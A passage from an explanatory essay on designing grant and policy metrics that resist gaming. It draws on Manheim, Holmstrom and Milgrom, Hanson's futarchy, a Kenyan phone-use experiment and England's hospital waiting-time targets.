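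A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty. If an agency randomly gives half of the applicants a place on a programme and surveys everyone on the same day, a national change in the standards people use to rate their lives affects both halves alike. *Measuring Self-Reported Well-Being* (Heffetz and Caspi, 2025) supports using wellbeing questions this way, as a complement to more traditional outcomes. The comparison can still be biased if one half replies less often, if participants exaggerate to keep the programme running, or if the programme changes what they regard as a good life. For example, a training course that raises people's ambitions could leave them better off but lower their scores.

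## Building a metric that is costly to game

If a metric decides who gets money, someone will consider faking it. A designer can't prevent this, but can try to make faking cost more than it earns. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes a process in which designers work to understand the system and its goals before choosing measures. A fund that wants to pay for useful apps could adapt it as follows.

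### From a description of success to a formula

The fund starts by describing success in words, without mentioning the data it has. It could write, "People rely on the app for something that matters to them and would struggle to replace it," which someone could check by talking to users. Writing this down may reveal that the fund's members disagree. If some want the largest possible audience and others want to serve people whom nobody else serves, no single formula will satisfy both groups. Manheim recommends discussion and compromise in such cases, since a metric built on incompatible goals can be worse than none. The fund could also split its budget between the two goals and measure each half differently.

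Next, the fund lists candidate measures, including some that it would have to collect itself. Anything it leaves out of the formula gets a weight of zero. In Manheim's example, if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art count for nothing, so even a rough measure of them can be valuable. Hanson would similarly include every factor that matters substantially in futarchy's welfare measure, even if the best measure of it is noisy, because speculators tolerate noise better than employees do. For example, independent commissions could rank the beauty of city centres.

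The fund then writes down the easiest way to raise each measure without helping anyone, an exercise Manheim calls "pre-gaming". *U.S. News* published the weights behind its law school rankings. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students, which raised their median test scores, and by creating make-work jobs for their graduates. Someone doing the pre-gaming exercise would probably have thought of both tactics in an afternoon. People also react to much weaker incentives. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer.

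For the app fund, the list might look like this:

| Candidate measure | Cheapest way to raise it without helping anyone | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts active this month | Create accounts and have a script open the app | Nothing to a few dollars per account |
| Accounts active six months running | Keep the same fake accounts going | The same, plus a little upkeep |
| Deposits | Borrow money and park it in the app | About $4,100 per $1 million for 30 days, at 5% a year |
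| Network fees paid by users | Pay the fees oneself | $1 per dollar of fees |
| Users who say they would miss the app | Send the survey only to enthusiasts | Almost nothing, if the developer picks the sample |

These costs deter gaming only if they exceed what the fund pays out in return. Suppose the fund divides $25,000 among projects in proportion to the fees they generate, and those fees total $10,000. An extra dollar of fees then brings a small project almost $2.50, so its developer can profit by paying needless fees. If the fees total $100,000, the extra dollar brings only 25 cents, and the developer loses money.

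The fund should also identify the easiest honest way to raise the measure. An exam, for example, works well when students can raise their scores more easily by learning the subject than by cheating. Manheim warns against closing every loophole by prescribing methods. Paying teachers for classroom hours discourages them from preparing lessons, but if the school also requires set hours for preparation and meetings with colleagues, teachers can no longer decide which of these would help their pupils most.

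After choosing and weighting the measures, the fund assigns the measurement to someone with no stake in the result. In Hanson's example, a business that rewards its sales staff for happy customers shouldn't let them run the customer survey. This step can raise the cost of gaming more than any change to the formula. In the last row of the table, a developer who picks the sample can cheat at no cost. If an outside firm draws the sample at random from a reliable list of users, the developer has to influence a large number of real people. The list also has to be independent, unlike the file that Frank's founder gave JPMorgan's vendor.

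### Diversifying, hiding and randomising the metric

Manheim compares several ways to make a metric harder to exploit. One is diversification, which means using several measures so that a cheat has to fake more than one. But people may then find it harder to see what they should work on, and the fund has to pre-game every measure it adds. Diversification fails when one trick raises all the measures. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't stop them from cheating on the tests, and a script that uses an app from 1,000 accounts raises the app's user count, transactions and fees together.

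Secrecy prevents people from aiming at the measure directly. If they understand the goal, they may work towards it instead, expecting the hidden measure to reflect it. But they can't plan around a rule they don't know, or check whether the fund applied it fairly. People also gradually learn the rule by seeing who gets paid, and insiders may leak it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about a lender that approved loans with a secret algorithm. A fraudster studied its decisions for several months using 30 SIM cards, worked out the rule and took $30,000 in one day. Secrecy therefore suits a measure that the fund will use once and then change, as examiners do with exam questions.

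The fund can also specify the metric after the work is done. Having seen the results, it can discard a measure that shows signs of gaming, and that prospect discourages people from investing in fakes. Manheim would leave only part of the formula open, such as the weights, because evaluators with a free choice may pick whatever justifies the winners they already prefer. Even then, the losers may suspect favouritism, and everyone has to wait to learn what the fund values. An uninvolved party should make the choice. Optimism's fourth round used a version of this method, in which voters weighted measures from a list after most of the work was done.

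Instead of choosing the weights itself, the fund can publish the measures and the possible sets of weights, then pick one set by lottery after the work is done. If it fixes the lottery procedure in advance, nobody can accuse it of choosing weights to help a friend. However, some projects will lose through bad luck, and random weights don't reflect the importance of what is being measured. A lottery also offers little protection against someone who can easily fake every measure. The fund can also use randomisation to learn, by randomly assigning different weights to groups of projects in advance and comparing the results.

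### When uncertainty improves the balance of effort

Ederer and colleagues trace the idea that uncertainty discourages gaming to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. They use a model to examine when this benefit outweighs its drawbacks. In the model, a worker has two tasks and knows which he finds easier. The employer doesn't know, and wants him to do a reasonable amount of both. Pay is a linear function of measured performance on each task.

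If the employer publishes the weights, the worker concentrates too much on the task he finds easier. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second. Ederer and colleagues prove that no published linear scheme can get both kinds of worker to put some effort into both tasks, even if workers can choose from a menu of contracts. Instead, the employer can announce two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and pick one at random. The worker has to choose how to spend his time before he learns which formula applies.

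Suppose a developer has ten days to divide between fixing bugs and helping users. A day produces one unit of bug fixes or 0.9 units of help. If the fund pays $200 for a unit of either, she earns $2,000 by only fixing bugs and about $1,895 by producing equal amounts of both, so she only fixes bugs. Now suppose the fund will use one of two formulas, each equally likely. One pays $300 for a unit of bug fixes and $100 for a unit of help, and the other does the reverse. Only fixing bugs now earns either $3,000 or $1,000, while producing equal amounts of both earns about $1,895 under either formula. Specialising earns about $105 more on average, but many people would give that up to avoid the gamble.

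A developer who balances the tasks only partly still bears some risk, so the fund has to pay more to attract people who dislike risk. Ederer and colleagues show that for every random scheme of this kind, some published contract produces the same total effort while imposing less risk on the worker. Opacity is therefore worthwhile only if the fund gains enough from the better balance. A published contract does better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if he hardly minds risk, or if the employer gains little from balance. Opacity does better if he only slightly prefers one task, or if he strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are accurate. It also does better if the measurement errors on the two tasks move together, since spreading effort across both then does little to reduce the risk from those errors.

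These conditions fit some recipients much better than others. A lone developer who lives on the grant has good reason to hedge, while a company with many other sources of income can accept the coin toss and specialise. Gaming in the model means doing too much of the easier task, which is closer to misdirected effort than to fraud. If the developer could easily fake both bug fixes and help, she would do so and collect her $1,895.

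### Why easily faked measures should get less weight

Suppose the fund estimates each app's usefulness from its user count and pays according to the estimate. Before any money was involved, one extra unit of user count predicted one extra unit of usefulness, so the honest weight is 1. Once the fund pays with weight w, developers inflate their counts in proportion to w, because w determines what an extra user earns them. Some are better at this than others. Let G be an app's usefulness and a its developer's gaming ability, both measured as differences from the average. After the fund subtracts the average inflation, the count is

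M = G + w × a.

The fund pays on the score w × M. If G and a are independent, the average squared error in the score is

(1 − w)² × Var(G) + w⁴ × Var(a).

The first term is the error from using too little of the honest information, and the second is the error from gaming. With both variances equal to 1, the error is 1 at the honest weight of 1 and also at a weight of 0, so using the honest weight is no better for the fund than ignoring the count. The best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29.

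The damage comes from differences in gaming ability. If everyone inflated equally, Var(a) would be zero and the best weight would again be 1, because the fund could subtract the same amount from every count. The developers would still have wasted money on inflation. When abilities differ, a high count can mean either a useful app or a skilled faker. Björkegren and colleagues report that the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this "muddling". But if the best developers also find it easiest to raise the count, the inflation itself is evidence of quality, and the best weight can be higher.

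Frankel and Kartik point out in *Improving Information* that a designer has to commit to the lower weight. Suppose the fund pays with a weight of 0.59 and then has an analyst compare the counts with the apps' true usefulness. The best predictor in those data has a weight of 0.74, so the analyst recommends an increase. If the fund agrees, developers inflate their counts more, which makes the counts less informative. If the fund keeps re-estimating, the weight settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32 instead of 0.29. A fund or a search engine can hold its weights below what the data seem to justify. Competing lenders who all use the same credit score can't easily do this, because each gains by using the score fully. Frankel and Kartik suggest that lenders would need government policy or collusion to hold the weight down.

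Re-estimating a rule can also fail to produce a stable one. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which the most predictive of three behaviours was also the easiest to manipulate. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on unmanipulated data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining it on the manipulated data reduced the error to 1,491, but the next round of retraining raised it to 4,215, and the rule kept alternating between relying heavily and lightly on that behaviour. A rule that allowed for manipulation from the start had an error of 7.27 on unmanipulated data and 6.86 once people responded to it. The researchers chose the numbers to show how large the harm can be, so we can infer little about a typical programme from the size of the gap.

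In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study predictions whose inputs people can manipulate at a known cost. They propose testing each candidate set of weights against the manipulation it would cause. This requires an estimate of the cost of manipulation, which most funders don't have.

### The Kenyan phone experiment

Björkegren and colleagues measured those costs in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Digital lenders there base decisions about small loans partly on how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned to adjust their behaviour. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it recorded. The average weekly payout was close to the size of a typical digital loan, about $5.

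In some weeks, the app offered participants no incentive to change their behaviour. In others, it paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Comparing these weeks showed how much people changed each behaviour for a given reward. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the estimated costs of changing each behaviour. Receiving extra calls costs about 30 times as much as sending the same number of extra texts, and twice as much as making extra calls, which makes sense because somebody else has to place an incoming call. Complex measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varies, were harder to change than simple averages. People who described themselves as good with technology found manipulation easier.

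The researchers then built two kinds of rule to guess characteristics such as income and intelligence from phone use. The standard rule used the behaviours that best predicted each characteristic in the unmanipulated data. The robust rule accounted for the estimated cost of manipulating each behaviour. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly chose which rule each person faced and whether to disclose it. People who were told their rule saw the formula in plain language and had a calculator with sliders that showed how much different behaviour would earn.

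Disclosure made the standard rule perform 23% worse and the robust rule only 9.3% worse, so the robust rule reduced the performance loss by 59%. The standard error on the 9.3% figure is 4.2 percentage points, so values from about 1% to 18% are plausible. In the 2020 version of the study, the figure was about 8%.

The appendix also predicts how far the rules' payments for income would be from the ideal ones. With the formula hidden, the typical error is $3.57 for the standard rule and $3.58 for the robust one. With the formula disclosed, the errors are $3.88 and $3.59. The robust rule's error is thus about a cent larger if nobody knows the formula and 29 cents smaller if everybody does. A cheaper version estimated how hard each measure would be to change from hypothetical survey questions instead of an experiment, and had a predicted error of $3.64 under disclosure. A funder who can't run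 an experiment might therefore get much of the benefit from a survey. But for intelligence, the predicted errors of all three rules were almost the same, and the survey version did no better than the standard one.

This is good evidence that a published formula can survive some gaming, but the participants were individuals with about $5 a week at stake, while Optimism's largest awards were big enough to justify hiring programmers. The method also assumes that each extra unit of manipulation is harder or more expensive than the last. That is plausible for phone calls, since a person has only so many friends to ask, but a thousandth fake account costs about as much as the first. If the cost is constant, reducing a measure's weight may do little until a fake account earns less than it costs, at which point all such faking becomes unprofitable.

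### What Optimism's three variants reward

Before publishing a formula, a fund can test it on invented projects, including some that cheat. Optimism's formula, for example, has three variants: adoption (the month's level), growth (never below zero) and retention (the lower of two months). One invented project might have a steady 50 transactions every month, while another has none in the month before the programme and then alternates between 100 and 0. Both would have 200 transactions over four months.

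| Month | Steady: level | Steady: growth | Steady: retention | Alternating: level | Alternating: growth | Alternating: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The alternating project gets the whole reward when the metric is growth, and the steady one gets it when the metric is retention. A developer paid for growth can therefore save up activity for every second month. The alternating project is no larger at the end of the programme than at the start, but its developer is rewarded for each recovery as if it were new growth.

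Each month, growth and retention add up to the level. If a formula simply adds the three variants with weights A (level), G (growth) and R (retention), each new transaction adds A + G to the score and each retained one adds A + R. Alternating therefore raises a project's score if G is greater than R, whatever the value of A. Optimism's formulas complicated this by first rescaling each variant to run from 0 to 1. If the highest level is one million transactions and the largest growth is 200,000, a new transaction moves the growth score five times as far as the level score, so growth can matter more than its published weight suggests.

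Retention also has weaknesses. A tax app that people use once a year scores badly despite being useful, and a new project scores nothing in its first month. A bot that makes 50 transactions every month gets the full 200. Retention removes the reward for changing when activity happens, but it can't show whether the activity was real.

Testing a formula on invented projects can also reveal mistakes in how it combines metrics. Open Source Observer used a power mean with an exponent of 2, which squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root. This favours uneven scores, although Open Source Observer said it penalised "spiky" metrics and rewarded balance. A project that scores 0.5 on each of two metrics gets 0.5, while one that scores 1 and 0 gets 0.71, which benefits someone who can fake only one metric. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root,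 would give these projects 0.5 and 0. But it would also give low scores to honest projects that have little to show on one metric, so they would have a strong incentive to fake it.

### Caps, targets and logarithmic scales

A cap, such as Optimism's limit of 5% per project, restricts how much a single gamed project can take. A forum participant noticed that six of the 133 projects in a simulation Carl Cervone published seemed to reach the cap under all three formulas, and would together take 30% of the budget. Open Source Observer's method gives the money above the cap to projects in the middle, which makes fake projects in that range slightly more valuable.

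A target goes further, because everyone who reaches it earns the same amount. Manheim suggests that salespeople with a fixed target are less likely to steal credit from colleagues or harass customers than those who have to maximise sales. However, a target gives people no reason to exceed it, and those just below it have a strong reason to cheat. A target can also change what people regard as normal. After regulators limited how many hours airline crews could work, airlines began to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible.

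A logarithmic scale gradually reduces the reward for each additional user. Suppose a project's score is the base-10 logarithm of its user count, so 1,000 users give a score of 3 and 10,000 give a score of 4. A project with 10,000 real users that adds 10,000 fake ones gains only 0.3 points. However, a tiny project can gain a lot from a few fake users. Going from 1 user to 10 adds a full point, as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

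The scale also rewards developers for splitting their projects. Ten projects with 1,000 users each score 30 points in total, while one project with all 10,000 users scores 4. If the other projects in the programme total 96 points, splitting raises the developer's share from 4% to about 24% with no new users. A 5% cap on each project's share also rewards splitting. A project with 12% of the total score receives 5%, but three projects with 4% each receive 12% together.

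Only a payment proportional to size leaves developers with no reason to split or merge projects. A fund that caps payments or scales them logarithmically therefore has to decide what counts as one project, for example by adding up everything under common ownership before calculating the payment. Owners can hide their connection to a project by using separate companies or accounts, so the fund has to establish who is behind each one, as it did when counting users. A minimum size helps only a little. Optimism required 420 addresses, 1,000 transactions and ten active days, but a project with 10,000 users could still divide them among 23 projects that each met the address requirement.

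### Several measurers and a median

The people who supply the numbers can be dishonest or make mistakes, however good the formula is. Hanson suggests having several agencies collect similar data and process it in similar ways, then using the median as the official figure. Suppose three agencies report growth of 2.1%, 2.2% and 3.9%. The mean is 2.73% and the median is 2.2%. If the third agency had reported 39%, the mean would be 14.4%, but the median would still be 2.2%.

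One corrupt agency can still have a small effect. If the third agency's honest figure was 2.0%, its lie moved the median from 2.1% to 2.2%, which might be enough to change a close decision. But no lie by that agency could have moved the median above 2.2%, the higher of the two honest readings. To move it further, a briber would need to corrupt a majority of the agencies, which means two out of three or three out of five. For this protection, the fund needs extra measurements and must accept slightly less precision. When all three agencies are honest and their errors follow a normal distribution, the median's variance is about 35% higher than the mean's.

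Two of the three agencies can set the median by colluding, even without a bribe. If one ministry appoints all three heads, they may all know which figure it wants. An agency that fears looking incompetent may also copy the others, in which case three reports contain little more information than one. Requiring all the agencies to submit sealed reports at the same time makes copying harder.

Taking the median doesn't remove errors that all the agencies share, even when every agency is honest. If all three take deposit totals from the same website, any error on that website appears in all three reports. They would also all count $10 million that someone had deposited just for the month, because the money is in the app. Hanson's suggestion that agencies use similar data and methods keeps their figures comparable but makes such shared errors more likely. A fund can reduce the risk by having one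 agency work from transaction records, another survey a random sample of users and a third examine a few apps in detail. The three would first have to convert their findings to a common scale, but a developer who wanted to move the median would then have to fool at least two of them in different ways.

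## Deciding how much authority the metric should have

Once a fund has a formula and people to measure its inputs, it has to decide how much authority to give the scores. It can pay the top-scoring apps automatically, with nobody able to intervene. It can pay them unless a review panel stops the payment. Or it can leave the decision to a committee, which considers the scores along with everything else it knows. Giving the scores more authority leaves less room for favouritism, but it also lets a cheat gain more by gaming the formula.

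Making the metric advisory protects against gaming less than it seems to. If a committee follows the scores nine times out of ten, a fake user still earns, on average, about nine-tenths of what it would under an automatic formula.

### Why weak rewards can beat strong ones

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why an employer might pay a flat wage even when it can measure part of the job well. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the tests didn't cover.

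The argument starts with a worker who divides her time between two tasks, only one of which her employer can measure. For a flat salary, she is willing to work some hours and divide them as the employer asks. Once the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, she gives up bonus pay for every hour she spends on the other one. She therefore moves some hours to the measured task and also works extra hours on it. The employer has to weigh the additional measured work against the unmeasured work it loses.

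Suppose a teacher on a flat salary spends 20 hours a week on test preparation and 20 on discussions that teach pupils to reason. An hour of test preparation is worth £10 to the pupils, and an hour of discussion is worth £16. For every £1 of hourly bonus, she adds an hour of test preparation and drops half an hour of discussion. A bonus of £b also costs her b²/2 pounds in tiredness and lost evenings, which the school has to make up in her pay. (The bonus itself needn't cost the school anything overall, because it can lower the basic salary to match.) The net weekly gain is

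10b − 16 × b/2 − b²/2 = 2b − b²/2.

| Hourly bonus | Extra test preparation | Lost discussion | Cost to the teacher | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 hours | 0 hours | £0 | £0 |
| £2 | 2 hours (£20) | 1 hour (£16) | £2 | £2 |
| £4 | 4 hours (£40) | 2 hours (£32) | £8 | £0 |
| £10 | 10 hours (£100) | 5 hours (£80) | £50 | −£30 |

A head teacher who looked only at test preparation would choose the £10 bonus and expect a gain of £50, but the school would lose £30. The best bonus is £2. If an hour of discussion were worth £20 or more, the best bonus would be zero.

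Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a builder remodeling a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. If the builder can move time freely between finishing on schedule and these unmeasured qualities, any reward for punctuality leads the builder to spend no time on them, so a fixed fee is best.

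The argument assumes that people will do some useful work without a bonus. This is plausible for teachers and many software developers, but someone who runs a bot farm does nothing useful at any level of reward. A fund that lowers its payments per user therefore helps honest developers balance their work better, but only makes the bot farm less profitable.

Strong rewards can also be safe if the employer separates the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom would give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. A fund could pay one team according to how many users it attracts and give another a fixed grant for security work. It can also help if people bear the unmeasured consequences themselves. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue before costs, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit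 incentive pay. Franchisees also own the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason not to damage it to raise this month's sales.

### Hanson's reply about speculators

Hanson argues that the teacher example doesn't apply to futarchy. Teachers are reluctant to accept pay based on a noisy measure because they dislike risk and because their effort is hidden. Speculators are roughly neutral about risk, and no relevant hidden effort goes into their estimates. He would therefore allow noisy data in the welfare measure.

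He is right about the speculators, but other people carry out the policies they choose. Suppose national welfare includes test results, and a ministry proposes the £10 bonus. The speculators correctly predict that test preparation will increase, so the market approves the policy. The teachers then neglect discussion, just as they would have if their head teacher had proposed the bonus. It wouldn't help if the teachers were neutral about risk too, because Holmstrom and Milgrom's result holds even when the builder is.

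Hanson's reply does help if the neglected task has a noisy measure. Suppose the welfare measure includes a test of reasoning that is inaccurate for any one class but right on average. Traders can then predict that the bonus will remove £80 of discussion for every £100 of test preparation it adds. If the measure also counts the teachers' lost evenings, traders will reject the bonus. But if it leaves out either of these losses, even perfectly accurate traders will approve a harmful bonus.

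### The case against an official measure of welfare

Any official measure of welfare becomes easier to distort as it covers more of what people care about, because it has to include softer data such as life-satisfaction surveys. A measure limited to life expectancy and national income is harder to falsify, but it leaves out more of what people value.

If American colleges cared only about an official ranking that rewarded selectivity, staff numbers, gyms and alumni donations, they would pay people to apply, hire almost anyone to teach one small class, build terrible gyms and hold giant galas for donors. The ranking committee could switch to measures that are harder to fake, such as graduation rates and graduates' earnings. But colleges might then let everyone graduate, or close every department except engineering and computer science, which would really raise graduates' earnings but leave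 students unable to study subjects such as history.

Real colleges don't go this far, partly because they employ people who care about history and would be embarrassed by a terrible gym. If a college had to adopt whatever raised the measure, those people would have no say.

GDP has loopholes too. If a law made people pay each other $100 for a trivial service, such as a compliment, the payments would count as output unless statisticians refused to include them. A hundred million adults who each sold one compliment a day would add $3.65 trillion a year, more than a tenth of American GDP, and hardly anyone would be better off. A law that made people give each other $100 bills would not raise GDP, because a gift produces nothing.

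Hanson accepts that futarchy would magnify such errors. He replies that the risk arises whenever crude welfare measures influence policy, and that businesses have long managed similar problems when rewarding chief executives and sales staff.

Gaming is a larger risk under futarchy than with a finance minister who reads GDP figures, though the minister may also favour policies that make those figures look better. The minister considers a limited number of options and would reject the compliment law for reasons unrelated to GDP. Under futarchy, people could search for loopholes and propose laws that exploit them, and any that clearly raised the measure would pass under the basic rule. Businesses manage this problem partly by letting someone refuse a bonus that an employee has obviously gamed.

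### Vetoes and reviewers

Hanson's detailed design for futarchy does include several checks. Courts could reject rigged definitions of welfare and policies that violate basic rights, and markets couldn't approve policies that substantially change how welfare is measured. A second market could also veto a policy. Its traders would bet on welfare as the government will define it later, for example in a year. Someone who spotted the compliment loophole could bet that elected representatives would close it by then. If prices showed that traders clearly expected the law to reduce welfare under the corrected definition, the law would fail.

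This protects against mistakes that representatives will recognise and agree to fix within the year. It doesn't help with a flaw that nobody notices, or one that a majority likes. It also gives an advantage to representatives who privately know which changes are coming, a drawback Hanson thinks may be worth accepting.

A fund is more likely to use a panel of people. A panel that can only block payments is safer than one that chooses recipients, because it can't award money directly to a friend. It could still help the friend by blocking rivals for the same pot, so the fund should carry any blocked money over to a later round instead of sharing it among the remaining projects. The panel should also have a deadline, have no stake in the outcome and publish its reasons. Its members need information that the metric leaves out. At Optimism, for example, a veto by the grants council would not have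 corrected the market's error about Rocket Pool, because the council had made the same mistake.

In a decision market, leaving the final decision to people also changes what the prices mean. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million under a new chief executive. Under the current one, it would be worth $110 million if she is good and $80 million if she is bad. Traders think the two are equally likely, so on their information, the company would be worth $95 million on average if it kept her, and it should dismiss her. But the board knows whether she is good. If traders expect the board to keep her only if she is good, the share price conditional on her staying will reflect a value of $110 million. A shareholder who treated that price as advice would conclude that she should stay, even though the traders know nothing in her favour.

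To avoid this, Hanson suggests either having the informed insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know, or letting market prices determine the decision within a short, fixed period. In the second case, traders would value the company at $95 million with the current chief executive and $100 million without her, so the company would dismiss her. That is the right decision given what the traders know, but it doesn't use the board's knowledge unless board members trade too.

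A veto panel creates a similar problem. Suppose a proposal to a DAO has an 80% chance of being sound and earning $50,000, and a 20% chance of being a disguised theft that would cost $500,000. On average it would lose $60,000. If traders trust the panel to block thefts, they will price the proposal as a gain of $50,000 if it passes. The panel might then take the high price as evidence that the proposal is safe, when the price is high only because traders expect the panel to check. The panel should therefore judge the proposal before looking at the price.

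### Hospital waiting times in England

A metric with a lot of authority can do good even when people game it. Starting in 2000, England set shorter and shorter limits on how long patients could wait for planned hospital admission, from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in December 2005. According to the research organisation OHE, the limit fell to 18 weeks in 2008. The government checked progress monthly and published each hospital's results. Managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs, and successful ones gained more freedom to run their hospitals.

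Scotland shared England's health policy until devolution in 1999 and did not adopt this regime. It kept a 12-month waiting-time guarantee with little enforcement. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the new regime. It compared waits before 1999 with waits from 2000 to early 2004 in each country, then subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England.

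On this comparison, the regime cut the average English wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day. English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment than the Scottish trend would suggest, so they hadn't shortened waits by treating fewer people. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) had earlier estimated that the regime reduced the number of people waiting over six months by about 20% and the number waiting a year or more by close to 60%.

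England may also have increased health spending faster than Scotland. But when the 2008 study allowed for spending, staffing and medical need, the estimated reduction in the average wait was slightly larger, at 16 days. The study found no significant reduction in emergency admissions or in how long patients stayed in hospital for planned care. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland. Shorter waiting lists may not have caused that fall, but it doesn't suggest that care got worse.

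Hospitals did manipulate their lists. They could suspend patients from the official list as unfit or unavailable, or remove them altogether. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated that quarter. When this share rose by one percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients that quarter, but also removed 14 more from its list and suspended 8 more. Some of these removals and suspensions were probably legitimate, such as when a patient had already been treated elsewhere.

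Suspensions can't explain the shorter waits, because the study measured the whole time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission. Removals are more worrying, because if a hospital removed a patient and never treated them, that patient would not appear in the waiting times or in the death rates after treatment.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence of gaming from official inquiries and other studies. Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to meet an eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, because the clock started only once they were inside. Other hospitals met a 12-hour target for finding emergency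 patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

The worst case fits the multitask argument closely. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Bevan and Hood point out that when a hospital reports meeting a target, the government can't tell whether the hospital performed well. It may have neglected unmeasured care, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or altered the data, and no systematic audit existed to distinguish these possibilities. For emergency departments, patient surveys give a partial check. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. Either the official figure was too high or patients overestimated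 their waits. But the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so waits probably did improve somewhat.

The regime thus seems to have helped many patients and seriously harmed a few. The average benefit doesn't help the patients who lost their sight. A better design would have let eye doctors overrule the booking target whenever a delay was dangerous.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) gives some reason to doubt that a target with less authority could have improved English ambulance response times as much. All four UK countries wanted ambulances to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but only England made this target part of its public star ratings, and only England met it. The target had existed since 1996, yet in 1999–2000 some English services still reached only 40% of these calls in time. By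 the end of 2002–03, after the target became a key part of the ratings, even the worst service reported almost 70%. These figures overstate the improvement because many services had altered their times, but the suspicious changes mostly seem to have involved calls that took between eight and nine minutes, which alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

Publishing a metric can also give it authority, even when it is officially only for information. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which some hospitals had their safety rankings widely publicised, others received theirs privately, and a third group received no report. The first group made significantly greater efforts to improve. Patients didn't switch to better-ranked hospitals, but managers were worried about their reputations. A fund that publishes a league table of projects "for information only" should expect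 developers to compete on it, and some of them to game it.

Strict targets also require enough resources to meet them. England's waiting-time regime came with extra money. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) reports that the English health service was missing nine of the eleven waiting-time targets in its constitution's handbook, and recommends a limited number of targets based on how much care the service can provide.

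### Choosing a level of authority

An organisation can choose between these arrangements by considering how much harm a wrong decision would do, how much of that harm it could undo, and how much of the goal the metric leaves out.

The first two determine whether to pay for reviewers. Let p be the chance that a decision is bad, q the share of bad decisions that reviewers would catch, L the loss from a bad decision, r the share of that loss the organisation could recover later, and c the cost of a review, including delay and good decisions wrongly blocked. Review is worthwhile if

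p × q × L × (1 − r) > c.

Suppose 4% of a fund's payments are bad, reviewers would catch half of these, and each review costs $1,000. If the fund can't recover bad payments, reviewing a $5,000 payment saves $100 on average, so the fund should rely on the formula alone. Reviewing a $200,000 payment saves $4,000 on average, which is worth the cost. But if the fund can recover 80% of a bad $200,000 payment, for example by releasing the money in stages, review saves only $800 and the fund can again rely on the formula. The fund shouldn't assume that the share of bad payments stays at 4% as payments grow, because larger ones attract more determined cheats.

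The organisation should consider the unmeasured part of the goal separately, because reviewing decisions one at a time may not reveal what people have neglected. At the eye hospital, for example, every new appointment could have been proper. If people can shift effort away from something important that nobody measures, the organisation should weaken the reward, separate the tasks or use the metric only as advice.

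| Decision | Stakes | Can the organisation reverse a mistake? | What the metric leaves out | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small monthly grants to apps, by user count | Low | Mostly, by changing later payments | Some of the usefulness | Decides alone, with modest payments |
| Transfer of a DAO's treasury, by token price | The whole fund | No | Harm to users | Decides subject to a delay and a veto |
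| Hospital waiting times | Patients' health and managers' jobs | Not if a delay causes permanent harm | Most of the quality of care | Enforced target that doctors can overrule for medical reasons |
| National laws, by an official welfare measure | Very high | Often slowly or not at all | Much of what people value | Advises |

When these considerations conflict, how hard a mistake is to reverse should usually count most. A fund that overpays for fake users can reduce its payments next month, but a DAO can't recover a stolen treasury.

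## Detecting gaming

A review panel can block a gamed payment only if somebody notices the gaming. The cheapest methods compare summary figures, which can show that a metric has probably gone wrong but rarely who is responsible. Examining individual accounts or sending auditors to projects can identify culprits, but it costs more, intrudes on honest people and sometimes leads to false accusations.

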